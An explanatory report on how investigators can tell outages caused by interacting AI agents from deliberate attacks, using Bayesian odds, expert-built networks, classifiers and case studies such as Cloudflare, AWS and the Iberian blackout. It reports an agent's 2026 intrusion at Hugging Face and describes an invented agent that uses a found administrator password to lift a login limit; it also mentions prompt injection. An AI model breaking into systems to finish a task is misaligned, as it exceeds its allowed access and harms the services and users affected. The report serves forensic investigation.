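# How to tell an outage caused by interacting AI agents from a deliberate attack

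## Five possible causes of the same outage, and who holds the records

When online services fail in several countries at once, investigators have to determine what kind of event it was as well as which component broke. For a long time, they mostly had to choose between a technical fault and an attack. Companies now also give work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents from different companies can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and this can cause an outage that may look like a fault or an attack to outsiders.

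In November 2026, Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal network of the US National Security Agency all had failures within a few days. Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, described the worst week for such outages in 13 years. Some people suspected Russia or Iran and others suspected rogue AI agents, according to ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, denied that a cyberattack or a nation state caused the outages. In the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected that companies were ruling out an attack while admitting that they did not know the cause: "if you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?"

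His objection fits some of the denials better than others. Microsoft later published an explanation of how its outage happened. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reported that the head of the Federal Aviation Administration spoke of "zero evidence of anything AI-related" one day after the halt to flights, while his investigators were still looking for the defective equipment. He may well have been right, but a lack of evidence that early in an inquiry is much weaker support for a denial than a known cause.

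### How agents come to affect one another

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, define an agent by the loop it runs in. A language model plans a step, software carries it out through a tool (such as a browser, a database or another company's programming interface), and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. This loop distinguishes an agent from a fixed script. If a booking fails, the agent can retry, look for another supplier or try an approach that nobody foresaw.

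Agents from different companies sometimes message each other directly, over protocols made for the purpose. Each agent then works for a different person or organisation and only partly knows the other's information and limits, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) treats as a separate source of failures. Agents in a marketplace interact more loosely, by responding to prices and offers that other agents have changed. Agents can also affect one another without any exchange, because their tool calls use the same service.

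Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of how this could go wrong at scale. Many shopping agents watch the same few sellers. When one seller cuts its price slightly, the agents all switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all leave for the next seller. The market swings back and forth even though every agent has done its job. Reid and colleagues' consultations with industry in mid-2026 suggest that companies rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, so for now agents are more likely to interact through a service that many of them happen to use than by communicating directly.

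An *agent platform*, the company or software that runs agents, can keep a *trace* of each run, an ordered record of the agent's instructions, inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a fuller list of what a useful activity log contains, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and other outside material that reached the model, the chain of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons before acting or answering), logs from the software around the model, and timestamps and identifiers that link these records to a session. An ordinary server log shows that a request arrived, but a good trace can also show which instruction and which information came before it.

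### An invented outage

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it.

Vendor A, in Germany, runs agents that book deliveries. Vendor B, in the United States, and Vendor C, in Singapore, run agents that buy stock for shops and hotels. Agents from A and B call a language model hosted by an American provider, while Vendor C runs an open model on its own servers. The three vendors have no contract with one another. Their agents all read the same price feed, published by a British company, and reach suppliers and carriers through one login service in Ireland. Payment and booking companies in Germany, Australia and Canada also use that login service.

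At 09:00 one morning, the price of next-day stock falls by a third in the price feed. The purchasing agents cancel orders and place new ones, the scheduling agents rebook the deliveries, and each step needs a new login. The login service slows down, calls time out, and the agents retry, some in several sessions at once. By 09:20 the service no longer responds, and card payments and hotel bookings fail in three countries, mostly for people who have never used an agent.

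### The five explanations

The story above has one cause, but an investigator who arrives at noon knows only that the login service has failed and has to choose among five possible causes.

An *ordinary fault without agents* is a software defect, a bad update or broken equipment that would have caused the same harm even if no agents had existed. Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 is a recent example. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made gateway servers unresponsive when planned maintenance coincided with the North American peak and a shift of traffic from Teams, and the system then automatically redistributed traffic. A login service could have a similar defect, and the price change could be a coincidence.

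In an *emergent agent failure*, the interaction of several AI agents causes harm that no participant intended. The outage described above is an example. Such a failure can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault, because a login service that collapses under a rush may also have had too little capacity. The test is whether the service would have stayed up that morning if the agents had not reacted to the same signal and to the service's own slowness. Often there will be no broken part. Reid and colleagues note that a system of agents can behave in ways that no single agent does in isolation.

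An *undirected intrusion* occurs when an AI agent breaks into systems to complete its task, without anyone telling it to break in. An OpenAI agent did this in 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the example, one of Vendor B's agents might lose its connection halfway through a purchase, find an administrator's password in a shared file, and use it to remove the limit on login attempts so that its order goes through. Without the limit, the login service fails for everybody.

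A *directed attack* is harm that a person or state deliberately causes, with or without AI agents. For example, an attacker might flood the login service from hijacked machines during the minute of the price change, using the change as cover. Investigators usually look for the attack's *payload*, the part that does the harm. Where AI agents are running, the payload can be program code or text that instructs an agent.

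In the *mixed case*, an adversary triggers or steers an interaction among agents that then spreads by itself. An intruder at the British company might enter a false price, after which the agents act as they did in the story. Or the adversary might use prompt injection, placing instructions where an agent will read and follow them, and that agent's odd orders set off the others. In either case, nearly all the traffic that brings down the login service would come from honest customers' agents doing legitimate tasks.

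### Why "accident or attack" is too coarse

Public statements about outages tend to blame either an attack or an accident, and the undirected intrusion fits neither category. It leaves *indicators of compromise*, signs of intrusion such as a stolen credential, an address or a file that investigators can search for on other systems. In the example, they would find an administrator's password in use from an unfamiliar address minutes before the collapse. Anyone choosing between the two categories would call that an attack and start looking for an attacker, and in a period of political tension a government might name one, even though no person meant any harm. Vendor B may make the opposite mistake and record the outage as an accident once it establishes that nobody gave the order, while the agent can still use the stolen password.

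An outage inquiry needs to ask separately whether anyone intended the harm and whether anyone broke in, but published classifications do not always separate these questions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) divides harmful agent behaviour by the intent of the agent's operator. That suits its purpose of tracing an agent back to the account that runs it, but its "unintentional" class includes agents that someone else has turned against their owners' wishes by planting a web page. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists causes including poisoned training data, prompt injection and a tampered supply chain, and adds a null hypothesis in which a sound model does harm without any attack. This keeps investigators from assuming an adversary. However, the listed causes mostly concern a single AI system, whereas in an emergent failure every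 system may be sound.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews with three experts, all of whom considered patterns in the output the most reliable sign of whether a person was in charge. One expected an autonomous AI to do far more than the job required, such as disguising an entire codebase where a human intruder would disguise one function, and to use state-level skill for trivial goals. Vendor B's agent, which broke into an administrator's account to complete a stock order, fits the second description rather well. However, these are three people's expectations, and an attacker who lets an agent run freely might leave the same pattern. Such evidence changes the odds between explanations, by an amount statisticians call the likelihood ratio, but it is seldom enough on its own to identify the cause.

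The label also determines which rules apply. Ezell and colleagues cite the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harms such as disruption of critical infrastructure. An emergent failure that stops payments would probably qualify, but the same stoppage caused by an ordinary defect would not. A reporting duty based on that definition would therefore depend on a finding that takes weeks to reach.

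### Who holds which records

The evidence that could separate the five explanations exists in pieces. The table lists who would hold them in the invented example.

| Holder | Country | Records | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors A and B | Germany; United States | Traces of their own agents, customers' instructions | Other vendors' agents; the state of the login service beyond its error messages |
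| Vendor C | Singapore | Traces of its own agents and all calls to its own model | The same |
| Model provider | United States | Input, output, time, session and account for each model call from A and B | What the agents then did; everything from C |
| Price feed company | United Kingdom | Each price, who entered it, who fetched it | How readers reacted |
| Login service | Ireland | Login attempts, accounts, addresses, server load, changes of settings | Why a request came, and often whether an agent sent it |
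| Payment and booking companies (the victims) | Germany, Australia, Canada | Failed transactions, error messages | Everything upstream of the failed login |
| Network operators | Germany, Australia, Canada | Traffic volumes, times, source and destination addresses | The content of encrypted traffic |

The central gap, as Chocron and colleagues describe it, is that the harmed service and the model provider hold different records. The service sees actions, accounts and network traffic, none of which identifies the model session behind them. The model provider has logs that identify the session and the account, but it sees only what crosses its own interface and has no efficient way to find the relevant session among a great many others. In one of their examples, which is close to the invented outage, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's interface, and that company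 has the traffic but can't link it to the account responsible. With three vendors, the same gap occurs several times, and Vendor C's model calls never reach an outside provider.

Suppose every holder reads its own records that afternoon. The login service's engineers find a sudden flood of requests and may well suspect an attack. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes an outage that Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook for one. Vendors A, B and C each find that their agents behaved normally until an outside service stopped responding, and count themselves among the victims. The model provider finds a busy half hour in its logs. The British company finds a price change that is either genuine or false, and only its own records of who entered the figure can distinguish the mixed case from the emergent failure. Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution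 chain, in which the records needed to reconstruct the event exist but nobody can join them across organisations.

Some of the evidence may also be missing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that businesses that deploy agents cannot always monitor the material users give the agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that manipulated input may exist only shortly before or during an agent's run. In the login outage, a planted instruction that has since vanished may be the only thing that distinguishes a mixed case from an accident.

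No single authority has the power to collect the rest, either. The holders in the table are in seven countries, and what each must keep and hand over depends first on the law of its own country, though the law where its customers live may also apply. A German investigator who wants Vendor C's traces will often have to go through the authorities in Singapore or rely on the company's goodwill. In the European Union, the AI Act gives authorities access to the logs of high-risk AI systems, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", meaning the control of the company that receives the request, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains. An agent that buys hotel linen probably does not count as high-risk. Even if it did, an order to Vendor A would produce only Vendor A's logs, which show that a login service stopped responding at 09:20.

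## How much each piece of evidence shifts the odds

Vendor A's logs fit an attack on the login service as well as they fit an accident, so they don't shift the odds. Other records would, a few of them strongly. Investigators can calculate the size of the shift with Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, by comparing two rival explanations at a time. The first two to compare are an emergent failure and a directed attack.

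The investigator starts with the *prior odds*, which express how much more probable one explanation is than the other before anyone looks at the clue in question. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the outage was an emergent failure, divided by the probability of seeing the same clue if it was a directed attack. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

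Suppose the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of an emergent failure over a deliberate attack, or an 80% chance if those are the only two possible causes. The outage is invented, and all its probabilities are illustrative.

The login service's graph of the morning shows a flood of requests, slower responses, then timeouts. An emergent failure would produce such a graph with a probability of, say, 0.9, and so would an attacker flooding the service from hijacked machines. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The payment companies' error messages and the network operators' traffic volumes also have a ratio of 1, because they follow from the collapse of the login service, whatever caused it. Fifty such records would leave the odds unchanged, though they might make investigators feel more certain.

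### What an empty search is worth

Suppose investigators search the login service for malicious code and find none. This is evidence against an attack only to the extent that an attack would have left code that the search would have found. If 80% of attacks use malware and a search detects it half the time, the search finds malware in 40% of attacks and nothing in the other 60%. After an emergent failure, it finds nothing 95% of the time, because a search of many servers occasionally turns up unrelated malware. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, so the odds in favor of an emergent failure rise from 4 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

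The ratio depends heavily on how often attackers use malware, since some log in with stolen passwords and don't need it. If only 20% of attacks use malware, the search finds nothing in 90% of attacks, and the ratio falls to 1.06. Even a perfect search would raise it only to 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2. If 80% of attacks used malware, a perfect search would give a ratio of 4.75.

Finding malware moves the odds much further. In the first version of the example, the search has a 0.4 probability of finding malware after an attack and 0.05 after an emergent failure, so finding it turns odds of 4 to 1 against an attack into 2 to 1 in favour.

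A joined trace would be stronger evidence of an emergent failure. It would link the login requests to agent runs at Vendors A, B and C, and those runs to ordinary customer instructions such as "keep the hotel stocked with linen". Investigators might be able to build one in half of all emergent failures, since records are often missing. After a directed attack, they would get one only through an error or a forgery, with a probability of perhaps 0.02. A joined trace would therefore multiply the odds of an emergent failure, relative to a directed attack, by about 25.

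| Clue | Probability after an emergent failure | Probability after a directed attack | Likelihood ratio | Odds for emergent failure, starting from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of logins, then timeouts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| No malware (0.2 of attacks use it) | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 4.2 to 1 |
| No malware (0.8 of attacks use it) | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Malware found (0.8 of attacks use it) | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 1 to 2 |
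| Joined trace to customer instructions | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 100 to 1 |

If the investigators fail to join the records and do not know why, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.98 and the odds fall to about 2 to 1. If they learn that the vendors never kept traces, the failure was certain under both explanations, so it does not change the odds.

### Three traps

Investigators can easily count one clue several times. Suppose the login service, the price feed company and a payment company each search for malware and find none. Multiplying the three ratios of 1.6 gives a combined ratio of about 4 and odds of 16 to 1. But if all three companies run the same scanner with the same list of known malware, any code that one search misses will be missed by the others too. The three searches should then count as one, and the odds should be about 6 to 1. Even three different scanners would all miss an attacker who used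 no malware.

Prior odds can also shift with political tension. An investigator who shared the suspicions of Russia or Iran in November 2026 might start with odds of 1 to 4 for an emergent failure instead of 4 to 1. After the empty search, the odds would be 1 to 2.5, so an attack would still be more likely than not. After the joined trace, they would be only about 6 to 1 for an emergent failure. Starting from a different prior can be reasonable, because attacks may be more common at such times, but the investigator should then not count the same tension again as evidence of a motive. If the likelihood ratio is published separately from the prior, readers who disagree about the politics can calculate their own odds.

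The third trap is evidence that an attacker can plant or remove. The ratio of 25 depends on the 0.02 chance that a directed attack would still leave an innocent-looking trace. If attackers could forge such a trace in a fifth of cases, the ratio would be 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. Similarly, finding no malware is weaker evidence against an attack if the attacker could have deleted it after use. The investigators therefore need to know who could have written to each record, as well as what it contains.

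### Adding the mixed case

In both an emergent failure and the mixed case, where an intruder entered the false price, the joined trace would lead back to ordinary customer instructions with probability 0.5. It therefore cannot separate the two.

Suppose the prior odds of an emergent failure, a directed attack and the mixed case are 4 to 1 to 1. Multiplying each by the probability of the trace under that explanation gives 2, 0.02 and 0.5. The probabilities are then 79% for an emergent failure, just under 1% for a directed attack and 20% for the mixed case. The probability of an emergent failure was 99% in the two-way comparison. The trace nearly rules out an attacker who flooded the login service, but there is still a one in five chance that an adversary started the outage.

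Investigators have the same problem if they use only two categories and count the mixed case as an attack. The probability of the trace under "attack" is then the average of 0.02 and 0.5, or 0.26, so the ratio falls from 25 to about 2. To do better, they need evidence that differs between the mixed case and an accident, such as the price feed company's record of who entered the figure.

### The floodgate network

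Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, applied this kind of reasoning to Dutch floodgates. They considered a sensor that reports the wrong water level, which can close a gate and hold up ships, or open one and cause a flood. An operator who assumes a fault will replace the sensor, which won't shut out an attacker.

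A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The floodgate network has three layers. The top layer contains eight background conditions. Five of them make an attack more likely: easy physical access, easy network access, software in the sensor, missing firmware updates and no check on the integrity of the data. The other three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to weather, fouling or passing ships. The middle layer is the cause, which is either an attack or a technical failure. The bottom layer has nine test results:

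- a second sensor is also wrong
- the readings changed suddenly
- there is suspicious network traffic
- other components behave abnormally
- the sensor has no power
- the cable has deteriorated
- there is interference along the cable
- cleaning the sensor corrects the reading
- recalibrating it corrects the reading

In the terms used above, the background conditions set the prior odds and each test result contributes a likelihood ratio.

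The researchers had no data to calculate the probabilities from. Experts in the sector told them that there had been few or no attacks on Dutch water infrastructure, and the existing records of attacks and faults were too sensitive to share. The researchers drew the variables from a workshop of five experts and nine usable questionnaires, and five experts checked the diagram and found nothing to change. Ten experts then estimated the probabilities, in a second workshop and by questionnaire, and the researchers averaged their estimates with equal weights.

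Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, too many to ask about one by one, so the researchers asked for nine numbers and calculated the rest with a formula called the DeMorgan model. It works out the probability of an attack from the conditions that favour one, then reduces it for each condition that favours a fault. Before the operator has run any test, if all five attack conditions hold and no fault condition does, the network gives a probability of 0.97 that a wrong reading comes from an attack, or odds of about 32 to 1. Adding poor maintenance lowers the probability to 0.24, adding an exposed location as well lowers it to 0.06, and adding missing shielding to both lowers it to 0.02, or odds of about 49 to 1 against an attack.

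The researchers demonstrated the network on two made-up scenarios. In one, the sensor is hard to reach and badly maintained, the cable has deteriorated, and cleaning corrects the reading, so the network rates a technical failure as most likely. In the other, the equipment is well maintained but anyone can reach the cable, and a second sensor also gives a wrong reading, which points to an attack. These answers match common sense, but that is a weak test because experts' judgement went into the network. Chockalingam and colleagues had no real floodgate or test installation to try it on, and they leave open how much an operator should trust its results.

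Two of the traps could also affect the network. In the network, each test result depends only on the cause, so the results are multiplied as if they were independent. Suspicious traffic and abnormal behaviour in other components would probably appear together during an intrusion, and the network would count them as two separate clues. The experts gave their estimates after being told that the threat level was "substantial", so their numbers already reflect some political context. The researchers accept that the probabilities apply only to one type of floodgate in that context.

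An earlier version of the framework, in Chockalingam's 2020 doctoral thesis, had a third possible cause called "others", which would cover an operator putting the sensor in the wrong place. The floodgate network does not include this category. Its absence would be a serious loss for an outage involving AI agents, because undirected intrusions and mixed cases fit neither "attack" nor "technical failure". According to the thesis, the method also does not directly apply when several problems arise at once, as they do when payments and hotel bookings fail in three countries.

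Abbas, Chockalingam and colleagues write in *A Prototype Tool for Distinguishing Attacks and Technical Failures* that operators usually diagnose a technical failure when something behaves oddly, because failures are more common than attacks. This is a sensible prior, but it can lead them to miss the rare attack. The prototype stores past attacks and failures in a database and recalculates the prior probabilities as new cases are added. A similar tool for agent outages would need a database of outages whose causes have been established.

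### Classifiers for physical systems

Other researchers train software on examples of faults and attacks and measure how often it identifies the right cause. These measurements could give likelihood ratios directly. If a classifier labels 97% of attacks and 1% of faults as attacks, that label multiplies the odds of an attack over a fault by 97, provided that the outage resembles the examples.

Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, compared twelve models on a simulated small power grid. The training data lasted 22 seconds and contained eleven kinds of electrical fault and six attacks, which falsified either the scaling of the measurements or the GPS timing. On samples held back from those 22 seconds, the best model scored 99.88%. The researchers then ran the models on a separate six-second stream containing three faults and two attacks, and let a model abstain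 when its confidence was below 0.6. One of the two top scorers, a random forest, answered for only 49% of the stream, and another model for 11%, although both were right about every fault and attack period they classified. The neural networks answered for 98 to 99% of the stream, and the best of them was right 99.7% of the time during faults and attacks. These accuracies are high, but the stream contained only kinds of events that the models had already seen.

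*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) comes closer to the mixed case. It describes a classifier for a live research reactor that distinguishes six conditions, including a malfunction during a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to make a system unavailable. The classifier made only two errors on the test data, one of which was mistaking that combination for normal operation. However, the malfunction and the attack merely happen at the same time, whereas in the invented outage's mixed case the false price causes the agents' rush, and the classifier would have to recognise that one led to the other.

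Results are much worse when an attacker imitates normal behaviour. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) tests detection on bedside monitors in intensive care, where a strange reading can come from a sick patient, a loose sensor or an attacker. It inserts artificial attacks into 627 genuine recordings and keeps the originals to show what the monitor would have displayed without the attack, which a recording of a real attack cannot show. When the simulated attacker replaced the heart and pulse signals together, so that they still agreed with each other, detection scored 0.49 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

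A separate classifier, which had seen labelled examples of attacks, scored 0.97 at recognising them on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It scored at most 0.02 on genuine medical events. An investigator who knew only the first score might trust the label "attack" far too much, because the likelihood ratio also depends on how often the classifier gives that label to harmless or natural events.

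Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, argue that physical measurements alone are not enough. Methods based on physical laws handle noisy signals poorly, and methods that learn from measurements have few failures to learn from. Their approach, for solar panels and other small power sources, starts with the faulty quantity named in an incident report. It traces that value through the program, back to where it entered and forward to the commands it affected, then compares the path with patterns typical of faults and attacks. They tried it on five case studies, one of which explores how the method can reach the wrong cause. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. In the login outage, a joined trace would similarly let investigators follow the bad outcome back to the input that led to it.

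### The missing frequencies

Investigators can use Bayes' theorem to combine probabilities, but they have to get the probabilities from somewhere else. Power engineers can simulate a short circuit as often as they like, and floodgate operators at least have reports of past technical failures. For interacting agents, nobody has measured how often they bring down a service, how often that happens compared with attacks, or how often the records can be joined afterwards. The prior of 4 to 1 and the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 are guesses, and asking experts would produce better-informed guesses.

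Investigators can still calculate with ranges. Suppose the chance of a joined trace is between 0.3 and 0.7 after an emergent failure and between 0.01 and 0.1 after a directed attack. The likelihood ratio is then between 3 and 70 in favour of an emergent failure. If the prior odds of an emergent failure are between 1:4 and 4:1, the final odds are between 3:4, which slightly favours an attack, and 280:1. A finding of "no attacker" would hold for most of that range but not all of it.

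Most of the uncertainty at the lower end comes from the chance that an attack could leave an innocent-looking trace. Tamper-evident logs, in which later changes or deletions can be detected, would reduce that chance. If they kept it at 0.01, the lowest ratio would be 30, and an investigator who began with odds of 1 to 4 for an emergent failure over a directed attack would end with odds of more than 7 to 1. The odds between the mixed case and an emergent failure would not change.

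## Outages suspected to be attacks, and the records that settled them

Nobody has measured how often interacting AI agents bring down a service, but investigators have had to tell accidents from attacks when conventional software failed, as in the five cases below. These range from a failure inside one company, which its engineers explained within hours, to a market crash that involved hundreds of firms and whose causes people still dispute.

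### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out hostile traffic. At about 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, it began returning error pages instead of websites. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gives that time in his text, but his timeline puts the first errors at 11:28.

The engineers suspected an attack mainly because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the page. In the internal chat, engineers wondered whether this was a continuation of the recent Aisuru attacks, a series of very large traffic floods.

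The failure came and went because of a file that Cloudflare rebuilt every five minutes from a database query. The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a bot. At 11:05, Cloudflare had begun changing the database's permissions so that users could see more tables. Because the query did not specify which database it meant, it then started returning duplicate entries. The change reached the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good file when it ran on an old one. The network quickly distributed the result each time. Once the whole cluster had the change, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

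The bad file crashed the traffic software because it exceeded a limit of 200 features. This is hard to reconcile with Prince's figures, since he puts normal use at about 60 features and says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120.

An attacker can also send traffic in bursts, so an intermittent failure is about as likely in an attack as in an internal fault. If the network had changed state only when a new file went out, that would have been much stronger evidence of an internal fault, because an attacker would have no reason to keep to Cloudflare's schedule. Prince does not report that the engineers used this clue. From 11:32 to 13:05 they concentrated on a storage service that seemed to be slowing down other products, and tried manipulating traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37, a little over two hours after the first errors, they were confident that the bot file was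 the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and confirmed that an old one worked, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

Like the floodgate operator's cleaning of the sensor, the test of the old file shows that the suspected part was at fault if the fix cures the problem. It doesn't rule out deliberate damage to the file. To rule that out, Cloudflare had the record of the 11:05 change and the text of the query, which Prince published. Anyone who knows the database can see from the query why it would return duplicates.

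Other clues were available sooner. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, recorded errors from Cloudflare's servers rather than failed connections. This is evidence against a flood that fills the network links, though a flood aimed at the servers' software could produce the same errors. The effects also depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic software a customer used. The newer version returned errors, while the older one gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people. A traffic flood would be unlikely to have that effect.

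The failure of the status page was one of the main reasons for suspecting an attack, and it is the only thing the cause of the main outage does not account for. Prince calls it a coincidence and does not explain it.

### Amazon Web Services, 19 and 20 October 2025

Late in the evening of 19 October, Pacific time, the internet address list for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, became empty in AWS's Northern Virginia region. An intruder with access to the address system could have emptied it deliberately, so outsiders could easily have suspected an attack. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* does not mention any such suspicion.

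AWS maintains these lists with two kinds of program. A Planner regularly writes a new plan that sets out which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to apply the plans. The failure happened as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
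2. In the meantime, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started deleting very old plans. At the same time, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check was out of date by then.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address and left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan.

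Engineers identified the address system as the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. The empty list showed them what was broken, but to explain why it was empty, AWS had to know the order in which the two Enactors had written and deleted plans. AWS owned the Planner, the Enactors and the clean-up, so it had the records of the whole sequence. In the invented login outage, the equivalent records would be split among three vendors, a price feed and a login service.

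Customers had problems for another twelve hours after the repair. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had built up more work than it could finish, a kind of overload that can outlast its cause. Later, the automatic checks on network equipment alternated between failing and passing because new machines came into service before their network settings reached them. So both AWS and Cloudflare had failures that came and went without an attacker. An investigator who arrived at nine in the morning would have seen the alternating checks more than six hours after the original fault was gone.

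The case resembles an emergent agent failure because each Enactor did what it was designed to do and the harm came from their interaction. But AWS found a specific defect it can fix, a check that could go out of date, and the agents in the hypothetical outage might have no such defect.

AWS does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow. An adversary who knew about the flaw could have triggered it by causing that delay. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that this happened, but the later steps would have looked the same if it had.

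### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. That day, Spain's national cybersecurity institute did not rule out a coordinated attack, according to El Cronista (2025), and Portugal was also looking into the possibility.

Two days after the blackout, the Spanish government formed a committee with one working group for the electrical system and another for cybersecurity. The committee approved its report, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, on 16 June, seven weeks after the outage.

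The cybersecurity group sent six teams, with at least 60 people, to the control centres of 14 companies, while another 15 people analysed the material. They collected about 133 gigabytes of data. The group decided in advance what signs an attack could have left:

- unauthorised access to a control centre
- an intruder moving from one system to another
- malicious code
- unauthorised changes
- denial of service
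- attempts to exploit vulnerabilities
- commands or signals that could have disturbed other systems

The teams examined login records, firewalls, malware protection, network sensors and activity logs. They gave the highest priority to the period that included the 15 minutes before the event, then to the rest of that morning, the day before and earlier days. They also checked more than 1,000 public internet addresses against databases of threats and vulnerabilities, studied past attacks on power grids in other countries to learn which methods to look for, and watched forums where attackers claim responsibility or sell stolen data.

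The committee reported no evidence of an attack "in the entities analysed". Its teams reviewed systems on site at the control centres, but planned to assess the power plants that depend on them using documents and data requested from the control centres. Some companies had no central store of activity logs, and others did not send every useful log to theirs. Some had not properly separated their office networks from the networks that control equipment. Cooperation was voluntary, and some information had not arrived by the time the committee finished.

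These gaps limit how far the empty search shifts the odds. Suppose that half of all possible attacks would come through a control centre, where the search would find 80% of them, and half through a plant, where it would find 20%. The search would then miss half of all attacks. If it never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would only double the odds against an attack. (These numbers are invented.)

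The electrical evidence is more persuasive. The other working group asked companies for voltage, frequency and power measurements, the order in which equipment disconnected and why, and all the alarms from their control systems. The committee's secretariat sent 111 letters containing 770 requests, and the companies answered most of them. The group used the answers to reconstruct the collapse. The grid had too little equipment able to hold voltage steady, partly because a plant in the south had broken down the evening before and the grid operator had not replaced it. Operators responded to two oscillations, at 12:03 and 12:19, with measures that also raised the voltage. High voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and made more generators disconnect.

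This explanation doesn't require an attack, but the chain reaction would have looked similar if an intruder had disconnected the first generators. The committee linked the 12:03 oscillation to one installation, whose name it removed from the public version, and suspected that some generators had disconnected before the rules allowed. Those plants' records are therefore the ones that could reveal a mixed case, but the cybersecurity group examined the plants less closely than the control centres.

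ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes a second investigation, which had wider access and more time. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two people from grid operators outside Spain and Portugal. The panel published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. It, too, found several interacting causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control and generators that disconnected. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the October findings indicated a cyberattack. It also reported that some data were missing and some losses of generation remained unexplained.

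WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as still lacking some data, particularly about the generators that disconnected before the blackout. Digital Substation adds that the grid had too few precise measuring units for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Unlike existing records, which investigators can request again, measurements that were never taken can't be obtained later.

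### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated the fall jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading.

The regulators published preliminary findings twelve days later (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). They were particularly interested in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that about 250 firms had traded it between 2 and 3 p.m., and that one had only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. A firm that only sells during a crash might be trying to push the price down.

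The final report, dated 30 September 2010 on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) page, gave a more innocent explanation. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller already owned shares and was hedging by selling futures to limit its losses if shares fell. It used a program to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so the program sold faster as trading increased. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If worried traders then doubled the volume, it would try to sell 9,000.

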